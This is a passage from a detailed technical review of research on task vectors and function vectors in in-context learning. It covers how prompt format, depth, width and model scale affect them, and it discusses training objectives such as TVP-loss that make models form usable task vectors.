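For σ = 1/4 this is 1.21, which matches the baseline. (The paper gives 1/4 as the variance, but the error would then be 2.33.) Predictions based only on which weight has a mean of 1 would have an error of 6σ², or about 0.38. Using the vector gives a lower error, so it holds more than a label for one of six groups. The error is still above zero, so the vector holds only an approximation of w.

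Even this result depends on using 50 prompts for each w. With one prompt, the vector was no better than guessing, and it improved steadily with 2, 5, 10 and then 50 prompts. The researchers describe vectors from more prompts as more concentrated, which implies that they averaged across prompts, but their formula uses the prompts only to choose the best layer.

The paper attributes the single-prompt failure to the continuous range of w, since two regression tasks can be almost identical and hard to tell apart. But one prompt with six demonstrations already determines w, so the model apparently doesn't store w in one hidden state without other information mixed in. Averaging would then help by cancelling out that other information.

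In pretrained models, a vector taken from a single prompt is usually enough to trigger the task. Hendel and colleagues took each of their vectors from one prompt, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that function vectors from single prompts with three to ten demonstrations also work.

### The prompt format decides whether a vector forms

Yang and colleagues also trained models on prompts with a separator between input and output, as in "hot → cold". They looked for vectors in three formats:

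| Training format | Zero-shot prompt | Tokens tested | Usable vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y, x, y, … | z, query | outputs and z | yes |
| x, z, y, x, z, y, … | query, z | separators | no |
| z, x, z, y, x, z, y, … | z, query, z | outputs and first z | no |

They tried four ways of extracting and inserting the vector, in case one method had missed it. Three were variants of methods described earlier (replacing the state, adding a difference and using the principal direction), and the fourth learned a mixture of the old and new states at every layer. They found a vector with all four methods in the alternating format, although the learned mixture did slightly worse, and with none of them in the other two formats.

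In the alternating format, attention patterns suggest that the model may form the vector by keeping a running summary of the task at the output tokens and updating it with every demonstration. In the second layer, each input attends mostly to the output just before it, and each output attends to itself and to the previous output. This pattern did not appear in the format with separators, where the separators' states were nearly the same for every function.

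The opposite is true in pretrained language models, where the separator before the answer is the best place to find a task vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models learn what an arrow means from ordinary text, and then summarise the task at its position. In a model trained from scratch, inputs and outputs always occupy the same positions, so the arrow gives the model no extra information.

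However, pretraining on text can't be strictly necessary, because the small linear-attention models in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* were also trained from scratch and formed usable vectors at the arrows. Their tasks were simple enough for a single demonstration to specify, though.

The reason for the difference is still unclear. Another possible explanation is that an output token comes before the next query, so any summary there can't depend on that query, while a separator can mix the demonstrations with the query from the first layer on. But the third format also has output tokens before each query, and the researchers found no vector there either. A finding about where vectors sit in a model trained from scratch may not apply to a language model, or the other way round.

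### Deeper models have weaker vectors

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of layers from three to eight and the number of input dimensions from four to nine, using the alternating format and a fixed width of 64. Vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and on problems with four to seven dimensions, though many in that range were still noisy. With seven dimensions, the vectors were also fairly clear at six layers.

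On the standard six-dimensional problem, one layer was clearly the best in the three-layer model, but the best layer was less clear in the four-layer model. With five or six layers, no single layer worked reliably, and the average error was close to that of guessing. Models with eight layers did almost no better than guessing after 63 demonstrations, both on this task and on two others described below.

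The vector also changes as the prompt gets longer. With each demonstration, the error of ordinary ICL falls until it levels off, and vectors are clearest just before this point. In several of the models, that was at around the fourth demonstration. The vectors then became noisier, although the prompt contained more and more information about w. (This plateau is in the number of demonstrations shown to a finished model. It has nothing to do with how the loss changes during training.)

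Some deep models therefore form a task vector and then lose it. In the five-layer model on six-dimensional problems, the vector faded after the first few demonstrations. Averaging over all prompt lengths hides this early success.

Pretrained models mostly behave differently. In Gemma 3, for example, vectors for most simple tasks kept improving as Li and colleagues added demonstrations.

#### Which layer works best

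Yang and colleagues compared linear regression with two other tasks. In sinusoidal regression, the output is sin(w · x). In token offset, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, each with its own token, and the rule is

y = (a·x + b) mod 1000

with a equal to 1, 2 or 3 and b equal to 0, 1 or 2. This gives nine possible tasks. A single demonstration is usually enough to identify the task. For example, 7 → 15 is possible only if a = 2 and b = 1.

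In the three-layer model for linear regression, the second layer was usually best. In a six-layer model for sinusoidal regression, the third layer was best. For token offset in a model of width 256, the best layer was the fifth according to the paper's text but the last according to a caption.

They suggest that the best layer depends on how much computation remains after the model identifies the task. For linear regression, once the model has found w, it only has to compute w · x, which may take just one more layer. For the other regression task, it also has to compute a sine. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task. A six-layer model trained on linear regression doesn't resolve this, because it has no clear best layer.

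### Width and the shortcut hypothesis

Yang and colleagues varied capacity without changing depth by comparing widths of 64 and 256 in models with four, six and eight layers. The wider models had weaker task vectors on both regression tasks but clearer ones on token offset.

The researchers suggest this happens because a model with enough capacity can approximate the least-squares solution directly in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to store the task along the way. They give the same reason for the weaker vectors in deeper models.

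It may seem odd that a model could solve a regression problem without representing w. But the standard least-squares prediction for a query q can be written in two ways. With the demonstrated inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a list y, they are

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, then q · w

and

c = X(XᵀX)⁻¹q, then c · y

Both calculations give the same answer. In the first, w depends only on the demonstrations, so it could serve as a task vector. In the second, c contains one weight for each demonstration, and these weights depend on the query.

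A model given the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 can answer the query (1, 1) in two ways. It can find w = (2, 3) and take its dot product with the query, or it can add the two demonstration outputs, because the query is the sum of their inputs. Both methods give 5. A model that uses the second method can be perfectly accurate and still have no hidden state that represents the task without the query.

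Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of shortcut is harder to find for token offset. The model receives arbitrary tokens rather than quantities it can add, so it has to infer a and b and store them. A wider hidden state has more room to keep the nine tasks separate.

The hypothesis fits most of the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. It doesn't easily explain sinusoidal regression, where wider models also had weaker vectors even though the answer isn't a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs. Token offset also has only nine tasks, unlike regression, and a vector that selects one of nine needs much less precision than one that stores six continuous weights. This difference could explain the effect of width without any shortcut.

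The researchers also describe task information in deeper models as spread over several layers. This differs from the shortcut explanation, because a model that spreads the information out still stores it. Inserting states at every layer at once could help distinguish the two. The researchers' learned-mixture method does this, but they report its results only for the three-layer model. If it also worked with six or eight layers, that would indicate that the information is spread out, while failure would make the shortcut more likely.

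A more direct test would block the query's attention to every demonstration except the last output, from some middle layer onwards. Accuracy should fall only a little if the model has stored the task at that output, but a lot if it takes a weighted sum over the demonstrations, because it then still needs their individual outputs. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should be larger in deep or wide models than in the three-layer one. The closest existing evidence is that task vectors became more stable when Yang and colleagues limited each token's attention to its nearest neighbours during training.

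### Function vectors from 6 to 70 billion parameters

Todd and colleagues give the most direct comparison of function vectors in large models. The accuracies below are for zero-shot prompts. The third and fourth columns cover the same six tasks as before, and the last column covers 34 other tasks.

| Model | Heads summed | Without vector | With vector | With vector, 34 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
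| GPT-J 6B | 10 of 448 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% | 57.1% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 74.2% |

The vector is much more effective in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J on both sets of tasks. Each model's score counts only the queries it answers correctly with ten demonstrations. A stronger model's score therefore covers more queries, presumably including harder ones, so the comparison may slightly understate its advantage.

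But size alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J, and its vectors are no better. GPT-NeoX trained on 472 billion tokens and GPT-J on a similar 402 billion, while Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion. In these comparisons, the vectors improve only where training data also increases sharply and the model families differ in other ways.

Todd and colleagues also used more heads in larger models, roughly in proportion to each model's total, so the vector always includes about 2% of the heads. This is reasonable because individual heads tend to matter slightly less in larger models. The largest average indirect effect (AIE) of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. A vector built from only ten heads might miss much of the task in the largest model. Still, the table compares a sum of 100 head outputs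 with a sum of ten. Testing every model with the same number of heads would show how much this difference matters.

#### Comparing two sizes of Llama 2

The Llama 2 models are a fairer comparison because they were all trained on the same number of tokens. Todd and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent across the 7B, 13B and 70B versions.

Their results on list tasks, where the model has to transform the last item of a list, include exact scores for two of the sizes. These scores count all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given demonstrations.

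| Task on the last item | 13B: ICL | 13B: vector | 70B: ICL | 70B: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 96% | 22% | 98% | 93% |
| Capitalise | 94% | 63% | 99% | 93% |
| Plural | 89% | 43% | 98% | 69% |
| Capital of a country | 86% | 73% | 81% | 91% |
| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 67% | 43% |
| Company behind a product | 47% | 44% | 49% | 34% |
| English to French | 75% | 32% | 84% | 13% |
| Capitalise first letter | 85% | 89% | 67% | 60% |
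| Average | 78% | 49% | 80% | 62% |

Average ICL accuracy is almost the same in both models, but the vector's accuracy is 13 points higher in the larger one. This is better evidence that size can improve the vector itself, not just the model's performance on the tasks. But about two-thirds of the gain comes from past tenses, and on three tasks the vector does worse in the larger model. The vector for French recovers less than half of ICL accuracy at 13B and less than a sixth at 70B. Todd and colleagues also summed 50 heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

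### Removing heads in models of different sizes

Insertion tests don't measure how much a model relies on such vectors in ordinary ICL. To test this, Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads and measured how much ICL accuracy fell. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

They ranked the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over all tasks. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with those that had the highest FV or induction scores, and compared the results with removing random heads.

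Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either type had a similar effect.

Some heads rank highly on both scores, so a simple comparison mixes the two groups. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy hardly more than removing random heads, while removing the remaining FV heads still reduced it sharply. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads in larger models must come from heads that also have high FV scores.

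This may help explain why early research emphasized induction heads so much, since many of those studies used small models. The choice of measure mattered even more. On the token-prediction measure from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, induction heads were more important than FV heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew.

Differences in training data are unlikely to explain the main trend, because it appears within the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The result for the smallest model is less precise than the others because it has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in the largest Pythia model. A small model that fails at many of the tasks also has less accuracy to lose.

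#### Larger models don't have stronger individual heads

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in FV heads' scores as model size increased, even if these heads matter more in larger models. The highest scores were in the Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and the lowest were in the 70-million-parameter model and Llama 2 7B, at opposite ends of the size range.

The two results are compatible because the score measures the effect of restoring one head at a time. If a task depends on more heads in a large model, each head can have a modest score even though removing the whole group is very damaging. Todd and colleagues found smaller maximum effects in larger models, which fits this explanation.

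Yin and Steinhardt also added function vectors to prompts with shuffled demonstrations. This restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in every model except Pythia 2.8B, where the English-to-Spanish vector of Hendel and colleagues also did poorly. It worked in Llama 2 7B despite that model's low head scores, so weak individual heads can still add up to a useful vector.

They suggest that the number of dimensions in each head may matter. Each head in Pythia 2.8B has 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in other models of roughly similar size. The Pythia models with the highest scores have 256 and 128. But they propose that head dimension matters relative to model size, and by that measure Pythia 6.9B should do worse than Pythia 2.8B, because it has more than twice as many parameters but only 1.6 times as many dimensions per head. Yet its function vector worked. Head dimension may still matter,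 but one exception among 12 models is weak evidence.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

The link that Han and colleagues found between task decodability (TD) and ICL accuracy holds across model sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters in Gemma 2 and from 8 to 70 billion in Llama 3.1. Mostly the same tasks stood out in all these models. Finding the first noun, pronoun or verb was among the clearest word tasks, and AND, NAND, OR and NOR were the clearest binary operators. Han and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may learn similar representations of these tasks.

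It doesn't follow that larger models separate tasks better, because the correlation compares tasks within one model.

More recent insertion tests don't show a steady improvement with model size. Li and colleagues' vectors did poorly on two counting tasks in Gemma 3, even in the 27B model, so a lack of capacity is probably not the only cause. In Woo and colleagues' tests, function vectors raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B by less than three points, although that model had little room to improve.

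The dependence on prompt format that Opiełka and colleagues found does not disappear in their larger models either, and in one respect it was worse. Function vectors from French word pairs substantially raised the probability of a French answer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, even when the answer should have been in English. The effect was negligible in the 7B and 8B models.

Larger models may therefore pack more detail about the source prompt into the vector, including its language. They may also be better at French and respond more strongly to any hint of it. By contrast, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) found that in three multilingual models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a translation vector from prompts in one direction, such as English to French, also promoted correct translations into other languages. The study could not include larger models because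 of the cost. The experiments use different tasks, so they don't establish that vectors become more language-specific with size. Running the translation test on a 70B model would be a fairly easy way to check.

Comparisons of head overlap across model sizes need to account for the number of heads. Opiełka and colleagues found that the top 100 FV heads and the top 100 concept-vector heads have 28 heads in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 6 in the 70B model. Both overlaps are about three times what chance would give, because the 70B model has five times as many heads, which lowers the overlap expected from random selection from about 10 to about 2. The drop from 28 to 6 therefore does not by itself show that the two groups separate as models grow.

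### Why depth hurts in one setting and size helps in another

Yang and colleagues varied a model's depth or width and kept the training task the same. But from GPT-J to Llama 2 70B, the number of layers, width, number of heads and training data all increase. The results do not contradict each other, because no one has shown that adding layers alone strengthens a language model's task vectors.

The variety of training tasks is probably the most important difference. A model trained only on linear regression always does the same kind of task. Only w changes, so a task vector has to store six continuous numbers. A language model has to handle antonyms, translation and thousands of other tasks with the same weights, and a vector may need only enough information to select a task the model has already learned. A shortcut that works for regression would not help with most of these tasks. It may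 be more efficient to use the same few heads to pass on whichever task the prompt demonstrates.

The experiments of Han and colleagues support this explanation. Their small transformer had 12 layers, well beyond the depth at which Yang and colleagues found that vectors became unreliable, yet it formed a separate representation of each of its four hidden tasks. The representations overlapped only where tasks could share a method. Depth alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from representing tasks separately. Whether it does so seems to depend on whether separate representations improve its performance.

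This evidence is not conclusive, because Han and colleagues patched their averages into prompts that still contained demonstrations. Those vectors could change how the model solved a problem but might not have been enough on a zero-shot prompt. A limited set of tasks also does not guarantee a good vector, since an ordinarily trained eight-layer model did little better than guessing on the nine token-offset tasks.

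The two settings also measure success differently. Small flaws in a vector don't lower accuracy as long as the top answer is right, but in regression each flaw adds to the squared error. A vector of the same quality could therefore look good by one measure and mediocre by the other.

The results also depend on the extraction method. Yang and colleagues looked for the task either at a single layer or, with the learned mixture, at a single token across all layers. A function vector sums the outputs of heads from different layers, so it can still work when the task information is spread through the network. Building function vectors for the deeper regression models would show whether their task information has disappeared or is only stored where the usual method can't find it.

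#### How a model gets its depth

Two models with the same number of layers can also differ in how much they use the context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary transformers with grown and looped models. A grown model starts with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, and the copies then develop separately. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in each forward pass.

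In one experiment, small models saw eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. Each kind of image kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either use the examples in the prompt or memorise the labels. An ordinary 12-layer model relied more on memory than a looped model or a model grown from four layers to 12. It was less accurate than both on new images with new labels, which a model can label only by using the examples in the prompt. The grown model behaved much like an ordinary four-layer model.

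The researchers then changed the labels in every prompt, which made memorising them useless. All the models reached almost 100% accuracy, but the ordinary 12-layer model took longer than the others. It could learn to use the context, but relied on it less when memorising was possible. This resembles the shortcut hypothesis, although the alternative here is memorising labels rather than computing the answer directly from the demonstrations.

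Kapl and colleagues also trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model has 36 layers and 3 billion parameters, the grown model reaches the same depth, and the looped model applies 36 layers by reusing some of its 28 distinct ones. In all three, removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, despite having the same depth and training data.

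These experiments measure how well models use the context and which heads they need for it, but not whether one vector can replace the demonstrations. To test how depth affects task vectors, researchers could train models with 4, 12 and 36 layers on the same text, then insert hidden states and function vectors from each one. Repeating this with a narrow set of tasks and a broad one would show whether extra layers weaken the vectors only when the model has a shortcut.

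## Training a model to form a task vector at a chosen layer

In the experiments described so far, researchers looked for task vectors in models trained in the usual way. Yang and colleagues also added a task vector prompting loss (TVP-loss) to the training objective. This loss penalises the model when it answers a query badly from an inserted vector, which trains it to form a vector that works.

### The objective

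They use the alternating prompt format from their regression experiments, in which a placeholder z comes first and then inputs and outputs take turns. For a prompt with k demonstrations, the loss is

L = Σ_{i=1}^{k} [ ℓ(M(P_i), y_{i+1}) + ℓ(M([z, x_test]; h_i^l), y_test) ]

M is the model, and ℓ measures a prediction's error, such as its squared distance from the right answer. P_i is the prompt up to the i-th demonstration, followed by the next input. The left-hand term is therefore the ordinary ICL loss.

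The right-hand term is the TVP-loss. It uses a prompt that contains only z and x_test, a separate query from the same task. In this prompt, h_i^l, the hidden state of the i-th output token after layer l, replaces the state of z at that layer. The two terms have equal weight, and training minimises the average of L over random prompts.

The researcher picks the layer l before training and keeps it fixed. The loss trains the model to form the task vector at that layer, so the researcher doesn't have to search for the best layer.

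### One training step

With 63 demonstrations, one step works as follows:

1. Draw a task, such as a new set of regression weights. Write a prompt with 63 demonstrations and a final query, and draw the separate query x_test.
2. Run the model on the long prompt. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so this single run gives a prediction after every number of demonstrations, which covers all the ICL terms. Save the state of each output token after layer l.
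3. Run the model on [z, x_test]. After layer l, overwrite the state of z with a saved state, let the remaining layers finish and compare the prediction with y_test. Do this for each of the 63 saved states.
4. Add up all the errors and update the weights by gradient descent.

The gradient of the error on x_test passes back through the layers after l to the inserted vector, then through the copy in step 3 into the first l layers of the long run, which produced the vector. Training therefore adjusts the earlier layers to produce a useful vector and the later layers to use it.

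The long prompt has 128 tokens and the 63 short prompts have 126 in total, so a step processes up to about twice as many tokens as in ordinary training. It can take less compute than that, because the short runs are identical up to layer l and can share that part of the computation. The trained model has the same architecture as before and takes no more compute to run.

#### The two terms for one prompt

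Suppose the task is y = w · x with w = (2, 1), and the prompt contains the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 1. The next input is (1, 1), so the right answer is 3. If the model predicts 2.8, the ICL term is 0.2², or 0.04.

The separate query is (1, 2), and its answer is 4. With the inserted vector the model predicts 3.0, so the TVP term is 1.00 and the total is 1.04. Ordinary training would count only the 0.04, so it would change the model very little.

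Suppose that after some updates the predictions are 2.7 and 3.6. The ICL term has risen to 0.09, but the TVP term has fallen to 0.16, so the total falls to 0.25. The combined loss can therefore improve when ICL gets slightly worse, if the vector gets much better. Whether training real models requires this tradeoff is an empirical question.

The sum also includes vectors from prompts that are too short to determine the task. For example, (1, 0) → 2 alone gives the first weight but not the second. At best, the vector encodes the first weight and the later layers use a typical value for the second.

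#### What the loss does not require

A low TVP-loss, like success on any insertion test, does not show that the model relies on the vector in ordinary ICL. The model could learn to use the vector for short prompts and still use a shortcut for long ones.

Blocking attention to the demonstrations after layer l would test this. Yang and colleagues suggest such a block, though to save computation, and cite earlier work that cut computation in pretrained models by 45% in a similar way.

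### Results on three synthetic tasks

Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on linear regression, sinusoidal regression and token offset, tasks on which deep models had shown almost no usable task vector. For each task, they trained one model normally and four with TVP-loss, one each for layer l = 1, 3, 5 and 7.

After 63 demonstrations, the inserted vector did little better than chance in normally trained models. In models trained with TVP-loss at an intermediate or late layer, it was nearly as accurate as ICL. ICL stayed about as accurate as with normal training, so the trade-off in the invented example hardly occurred. The results were similar for shorter prompts.

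The method did not work well when the vector had to form in the first layers, probably because the model needs several steps to summarise a task. Each output token has to take in information from its input before the model can combine that pair with others, and layer 1 allows only one round of attention. Forming the vector in a late layer leaves less computation for applying it, but for linear regression, applying it only requires computing the product w · x.

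TVP-loss also helped in the three-layer model for linear regression, where a vector already forms under ordinary training. With the vector at layer 2, the error was lower than in the normally trained model whether the researchers used 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 prompts per task to extract it. But it took five prompts for the vector to match ICL, which is odd because every vector in training comes from a single prompt.

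### Prompts unlike those in training

The researchers then gave the eight-layer models ICL prompts of kinds absent from the training data, without inserting a vector. This tested whether learning to form a task vector changes how a model handles ordinary demonstrations.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar prompt | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Inputs squared: y = w · x² | Slightly better with l = 5 or 7 |
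| Linear regression | Logistic regression, outliers or noisy outputs | Equal or slightly better with l = 7 |
| Linear regression | Weights three times as large | Worse |
| Sinusoidal regression | Square root in place of the sine | Better |
| Sinusoidal regression | Logistic regression, outliers, noisy outputs or larger weights | Equal or better with l = 3 |
| Token offset | Task changes at the sixth position | Clearly better |

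The gain on squared inputs is slight and may not show that the model learned anything about squares. The inputs are symmetric around zero, so a squared input has no linear relationship with the input itself, and the best linear rule sets every weight to zero. A model could therefore improve on this test just by making smaller predictions.

The square-root test is also hard to interpret. The root has no real value when w · x is negative, which happens for half of the inputs, and the task definition doesn't cover those cases. Yang and colleagues treat sine regression as a linear operation followed by a sine, and suggest that a representation of the linear operation helps when the function after it changes. That may be true, but the layers after the vector were still trained only to compute sines.

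The result for token offset is the most convincing. The first few demonstrations follow one rule, such as y = 2x + 1, and the rest follow another, so the model has to ignore the early ones. Yang and colleagues think TVP-loss helps the model filter them out. A vector that must work by itself has to encode a single rule, and the model can update that vector at each new output token.

TVP-loss reduced performance in only one reported test, in which the regression weights were tripled. A model that solves the regression exactly should handle this easily, since least squares works equally well at any scale. The drop suggests that the vector represents weights accurately only within the training range.

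The best layer also differs between tasks. With four layers to choose from, the best one could look better than ordinary training partly by luck, so the cases marked "equal or slightly better" are weak evidence of a benefit.

### Hidden Markov models and automata

Regression prompts consist of separate input-output pairs. Yang and colleagues also tested TVP-loss on two artificial languages, where models learn from continuous sequences, as language models do. In both cases they extracted the vector from a single prompt.

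#### GINC

The GINC dataset contains documents generated by five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states, and each state makes certain tokens likely. The task is to work out which of the five models produced a text and predict its next token.

The model had eight layers and a width of 256. Each training document had 576 tokens, plus 192 dashes inserted at random positions, which did not count towards the loss. For the TVP-loss, the researchers drew ten more tokens from the same hidden Markov model and inserted a dash among them. They took the state of a dash in the long document after layer 5 and copied it to the dash in the short one.

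At test time, the prompts looked like "a b c - d / e f g - h / i j k -", and the model had to supply the token after the last dash. The model with TVP-loss did better than the normally trained one in all four tests:

- ordinary ICL
- prediction from an inserted vector
- ICL after replacing tokens in the prompt with random ones, with a probability of 0.1
- ICL when the underlying hidden Markov model changes at the second example

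Ordinary ICL improved even though the training documents contained no prompts in this format. But part of the improvement could come from the extra ten-token texts, which give the model more to learn from at every step. Training the comparison model on the same texts, without inserting a vector, would separate the effect of the texts from that of the vector.

The vector also has an advantage over ICL in this comparison. The first dash follows a short piece of text from the right source, so the state copied from it carries information about that source into the new prompt. The test prompts also come from the same five sources as the training documents, so the vector only has to identify one of five.

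#### RegBench

RegBench uses finite automata. An automaton has a set of states. Each state allows only certain next tokens, and the token chosen determines the next state. The researchers sampled 100 automata with up to 20 states each and a shared vocabulary of 40 tokens. Every state had at most ten possible next tokens, all equally likely.

Each prompt held 32 short sequences from one automaton, with a marker before the last token of each sequence. The marker carried the task vector at layer 4 of an eight-layer model with a width of 128. A prediction counted as correct if the automaton allowed the predicted token, since several answers are usually possible.

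TVP-loss slightly improved in-context learning and substantially improved prediction from an inserted vector. It also made the model more accurate when 4 of the 32 final tokens were random, and when 4 of the 32 sequences came from a different automaton. Accuracy generally fell as sequences grew from 3 to 4, 6 and 9 tokens, because longer sequences contain more transitions to track.

In both datasets, the vector forms at a special token just before the answer, similar to the arrow in a language model's prompt. Yang and colleagues had found no vector at such separators in normally trained regression models. The task and training format differ, but a loss that encourages a vector to form at a separator can evidently produce one.

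### Limiting attention to nearby tokens

TVP-loss rewards the model for storing the task in one place. Another approach is to make the demonstrations harder for the model to access. Yang and colleagues did this with sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to itself and the few tokens just before it.

The experiments used windows of 3, 5 and 7 tokens. Three is the smallest size that makes sense because an output token needs to attend to itself, its own input and the previous output, which may hold a summary of the task so far. An input token needs to attend only to itself and the previous output.

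The windows made task vectors more stable. In the five-layer model for six-dimensional regression, the vector normally fades after the first few demonstrations, but with each of the three windows it remained usable as the prompt grew, though ICL became slightly less accurate. Larger windows improved ICL but weakened the vector, and in some settings the vector was unstable even with a window.

The number of demonstrations the model can use helps explain both effects. A window of s tokens lets information travel s − 1 tokens per layer, so a model with L layers can use at most the last L(s − 1) tokens before the query. A five-layer model with a window of three can therefore use at most ten tokens, or five demonstrations. Six-dimensional regression needs six demonstrations to determine the weights exactly, so this model cannot be as accurate as one with full attention. With a window of seven,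 it can use up to 15 demonstrations.

The limit also explains some of the stability. If the vector depends only on the last few demonstrations, a longer prompt does not change how the model computes it. But the model also cannot keep improving the vector over 63 demonstrations, which would be useful on a harder task.

Unlike TVP-loss, an attention window needs no extra runs, and it reduces the compute used for attention. But it stops the model from attending to distant tokens on every prompt, even when those tokens matter, whereas TVP-loss does not restrict attention.

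### Does it help to force a model through a bottleneck?

The gains on unfamiliar prompts suggest that storing the task in one vector makes ICL more robust. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter version of this idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* and found no general benefit.

One study compared ordinary transformers with two-part models that had the same number of parameters. The first part reads the demonstrations and turns them into one short vector. The second part receives this vector and the query but cannot attend to the demonstrations. The two-part model therefore cannot use a shortcut that compares the query with each demonstration, whereas a model trained with TVP-loss still can.

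The tasks included several kinds of regression and classification, visual puzzles from IQ tests, a game about mixing potions, and real data on how switching off genes affects cells. On data like the training data, the two designs were about equally accurate, though the ordinary transformers were usually slightly ahead.

Mittal and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help on unfamiliar data. To test this for regression and classification, they spread the query inputs three times as widely as in training. All the regression models did badly, though the ordinary ones lost slightly less accuracy. Both designs did fairly well, and about equally well, on classification and on new combinations of familiar rules in the other tasks.

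#### The right vector with the wrong use

To find the cause, Mittal and colleagues checked what the bottleneck contained. In most tasks, a simple linear readout could recover the true task variables, such as the regression weights, from it. Explicitly training the bottleneck to contain these variables barely improved the results.

They then replaced the second part of the model with the correct formula, which for linear regression is the product of the extracted weights and the query. Accuracy on unfamiliar data improved greatly on most tasks. The vector had been good enough, but the second part had learned to use it in a way that worked only in the range covered by training. Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because its task variables are the weights of a whole neural network, which are hard to infer from examples.

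*When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a bottleneck does help. Each task mixes some of six modules, each a full set of weights for a small network, and the test uses mixtures left out of training. A model with a bottleneck succeeded on the new mixtures, while an ordinary transformer failed even though a linear readout could recover the correct mixture from its hidden states.

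These two results are compatible. In the successful model, the vector fed a component that generates the weights of a small network, and the researchers had built the tasks in the same way. Like the correct formula in the earlier study, this component gave the model a suitable way to use the vector. It also made the model more specialised. The model failed completely on tasks that did not combine the six modules, while the ordinary transformer had modest success.

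#### Han and colleagues' explanation

Han and colleagues offer another reason why the bottleneck made so little difference. In their experiments, ordinary transformers learned separate representations of the hidden tasks without any special design. They argue that both of Mittal and colleagues' designs learn the task variables, so forcing one to learn them adds nothing.

This is consistent with the nearly equal accuracy on familiar data, and with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that an ordinary transformer's hidden states did reveal the task. It is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that TVP-loss left ordinary ICL about the same on three synthetic tasks.

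A model can contain information about a task without storing it in one place where later layers can use it. When Mittal and colleagues edited the bottleneck vector to represent a different task, the model's answers changed accordingly, but they found nothing in the ordinary transformers that they could edit in the same way. In the eight-layer models of Yang and colleagues, the vector from ordinary training was nearly useless when inserted.

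The explanation also does not account for the gains on changed contexts and noisy examples. If ordinary models already represent the task as well as they need to, TVP-loss should not help there. TVP-loss may mainly train the later layers to answer from a compact vector, including imperfect ones from short prompts, which might make them less sensitive to a few misleading demonstrations. But the bottleneck models are trained in a similar way, so any advantage of TVP-loss over them would have to come from combining the vector with continued access to the demonstrations.

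The two groups also tested different things. Mittal and colleagues mostly moved the queries outside the familiar range or recombined familiar rules, while TVP-loss helped most clearly on prompts with conflicting or corrupted examples. The results agree where the tests are most alike. TVP-loss did worse with weights three times as large, and bottlenecks did not help regression with inputs three times as spread out. TVP-loss may therefore help a model ignore bad demonstrations without helping it extrapolate.

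### Scale and use on real text

These tests of TVP-loss all used small models and artificial data. The largest model has eight layers of width 256, which together contain an estimated 6 million weights, roughly a thousandth of GPT-J's total. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have used TVP-loss to train a language model on natural text.

The method is hard to apply to ordinary web text because it needs a second query from the same task, and web text isn't labeled by task. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers know which task produced each prompt, so they can draw another example from it.

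A related method avoids this problem by splitting a single text. In *Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models that keep a separate context vector beside the usual hidden states. From a chosen layer onwards, this vector slightly adjusts the model's weights. They froze the vector at a random point in the sequence and added a loss that measures how well the model predicts the rest without access to the earlier text.

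The researchers first tested the method on arithmetic with hidden coefficients. Each example gives two three-digit numbers, A and B, and the answer is aA + bB, rounded down, where a and b are the hidden coefficients. The model saw four examples of each task and was scored on the last two answers. For the frozen version, the researchers fixed the vector after two examples and then removed those examples.

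| Training | Vector keeps updating | Vector frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 79.0% | 15.3% |
| With the extra loss | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| With the extra loss and a penalty on abrupt changes | 78.6% | 77.5% |

A standard transformer scored 77.7% with the examples in its prompt. When the researchers copied ordinary task vectors from it, accuracy was only 36.8% or 40.7%, depending on the separator. This supports, with a different architecture and task, Yang and colleagues' main finding that ordinary training may not produce a good task vector, but a loss designed to train one can do so with little reduction in ICL performance.

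The vector's depth also mattered in 16-dimensional regression, where a vector frozen after 20 examples approached the best possible accuracy only when one layer remained after it.

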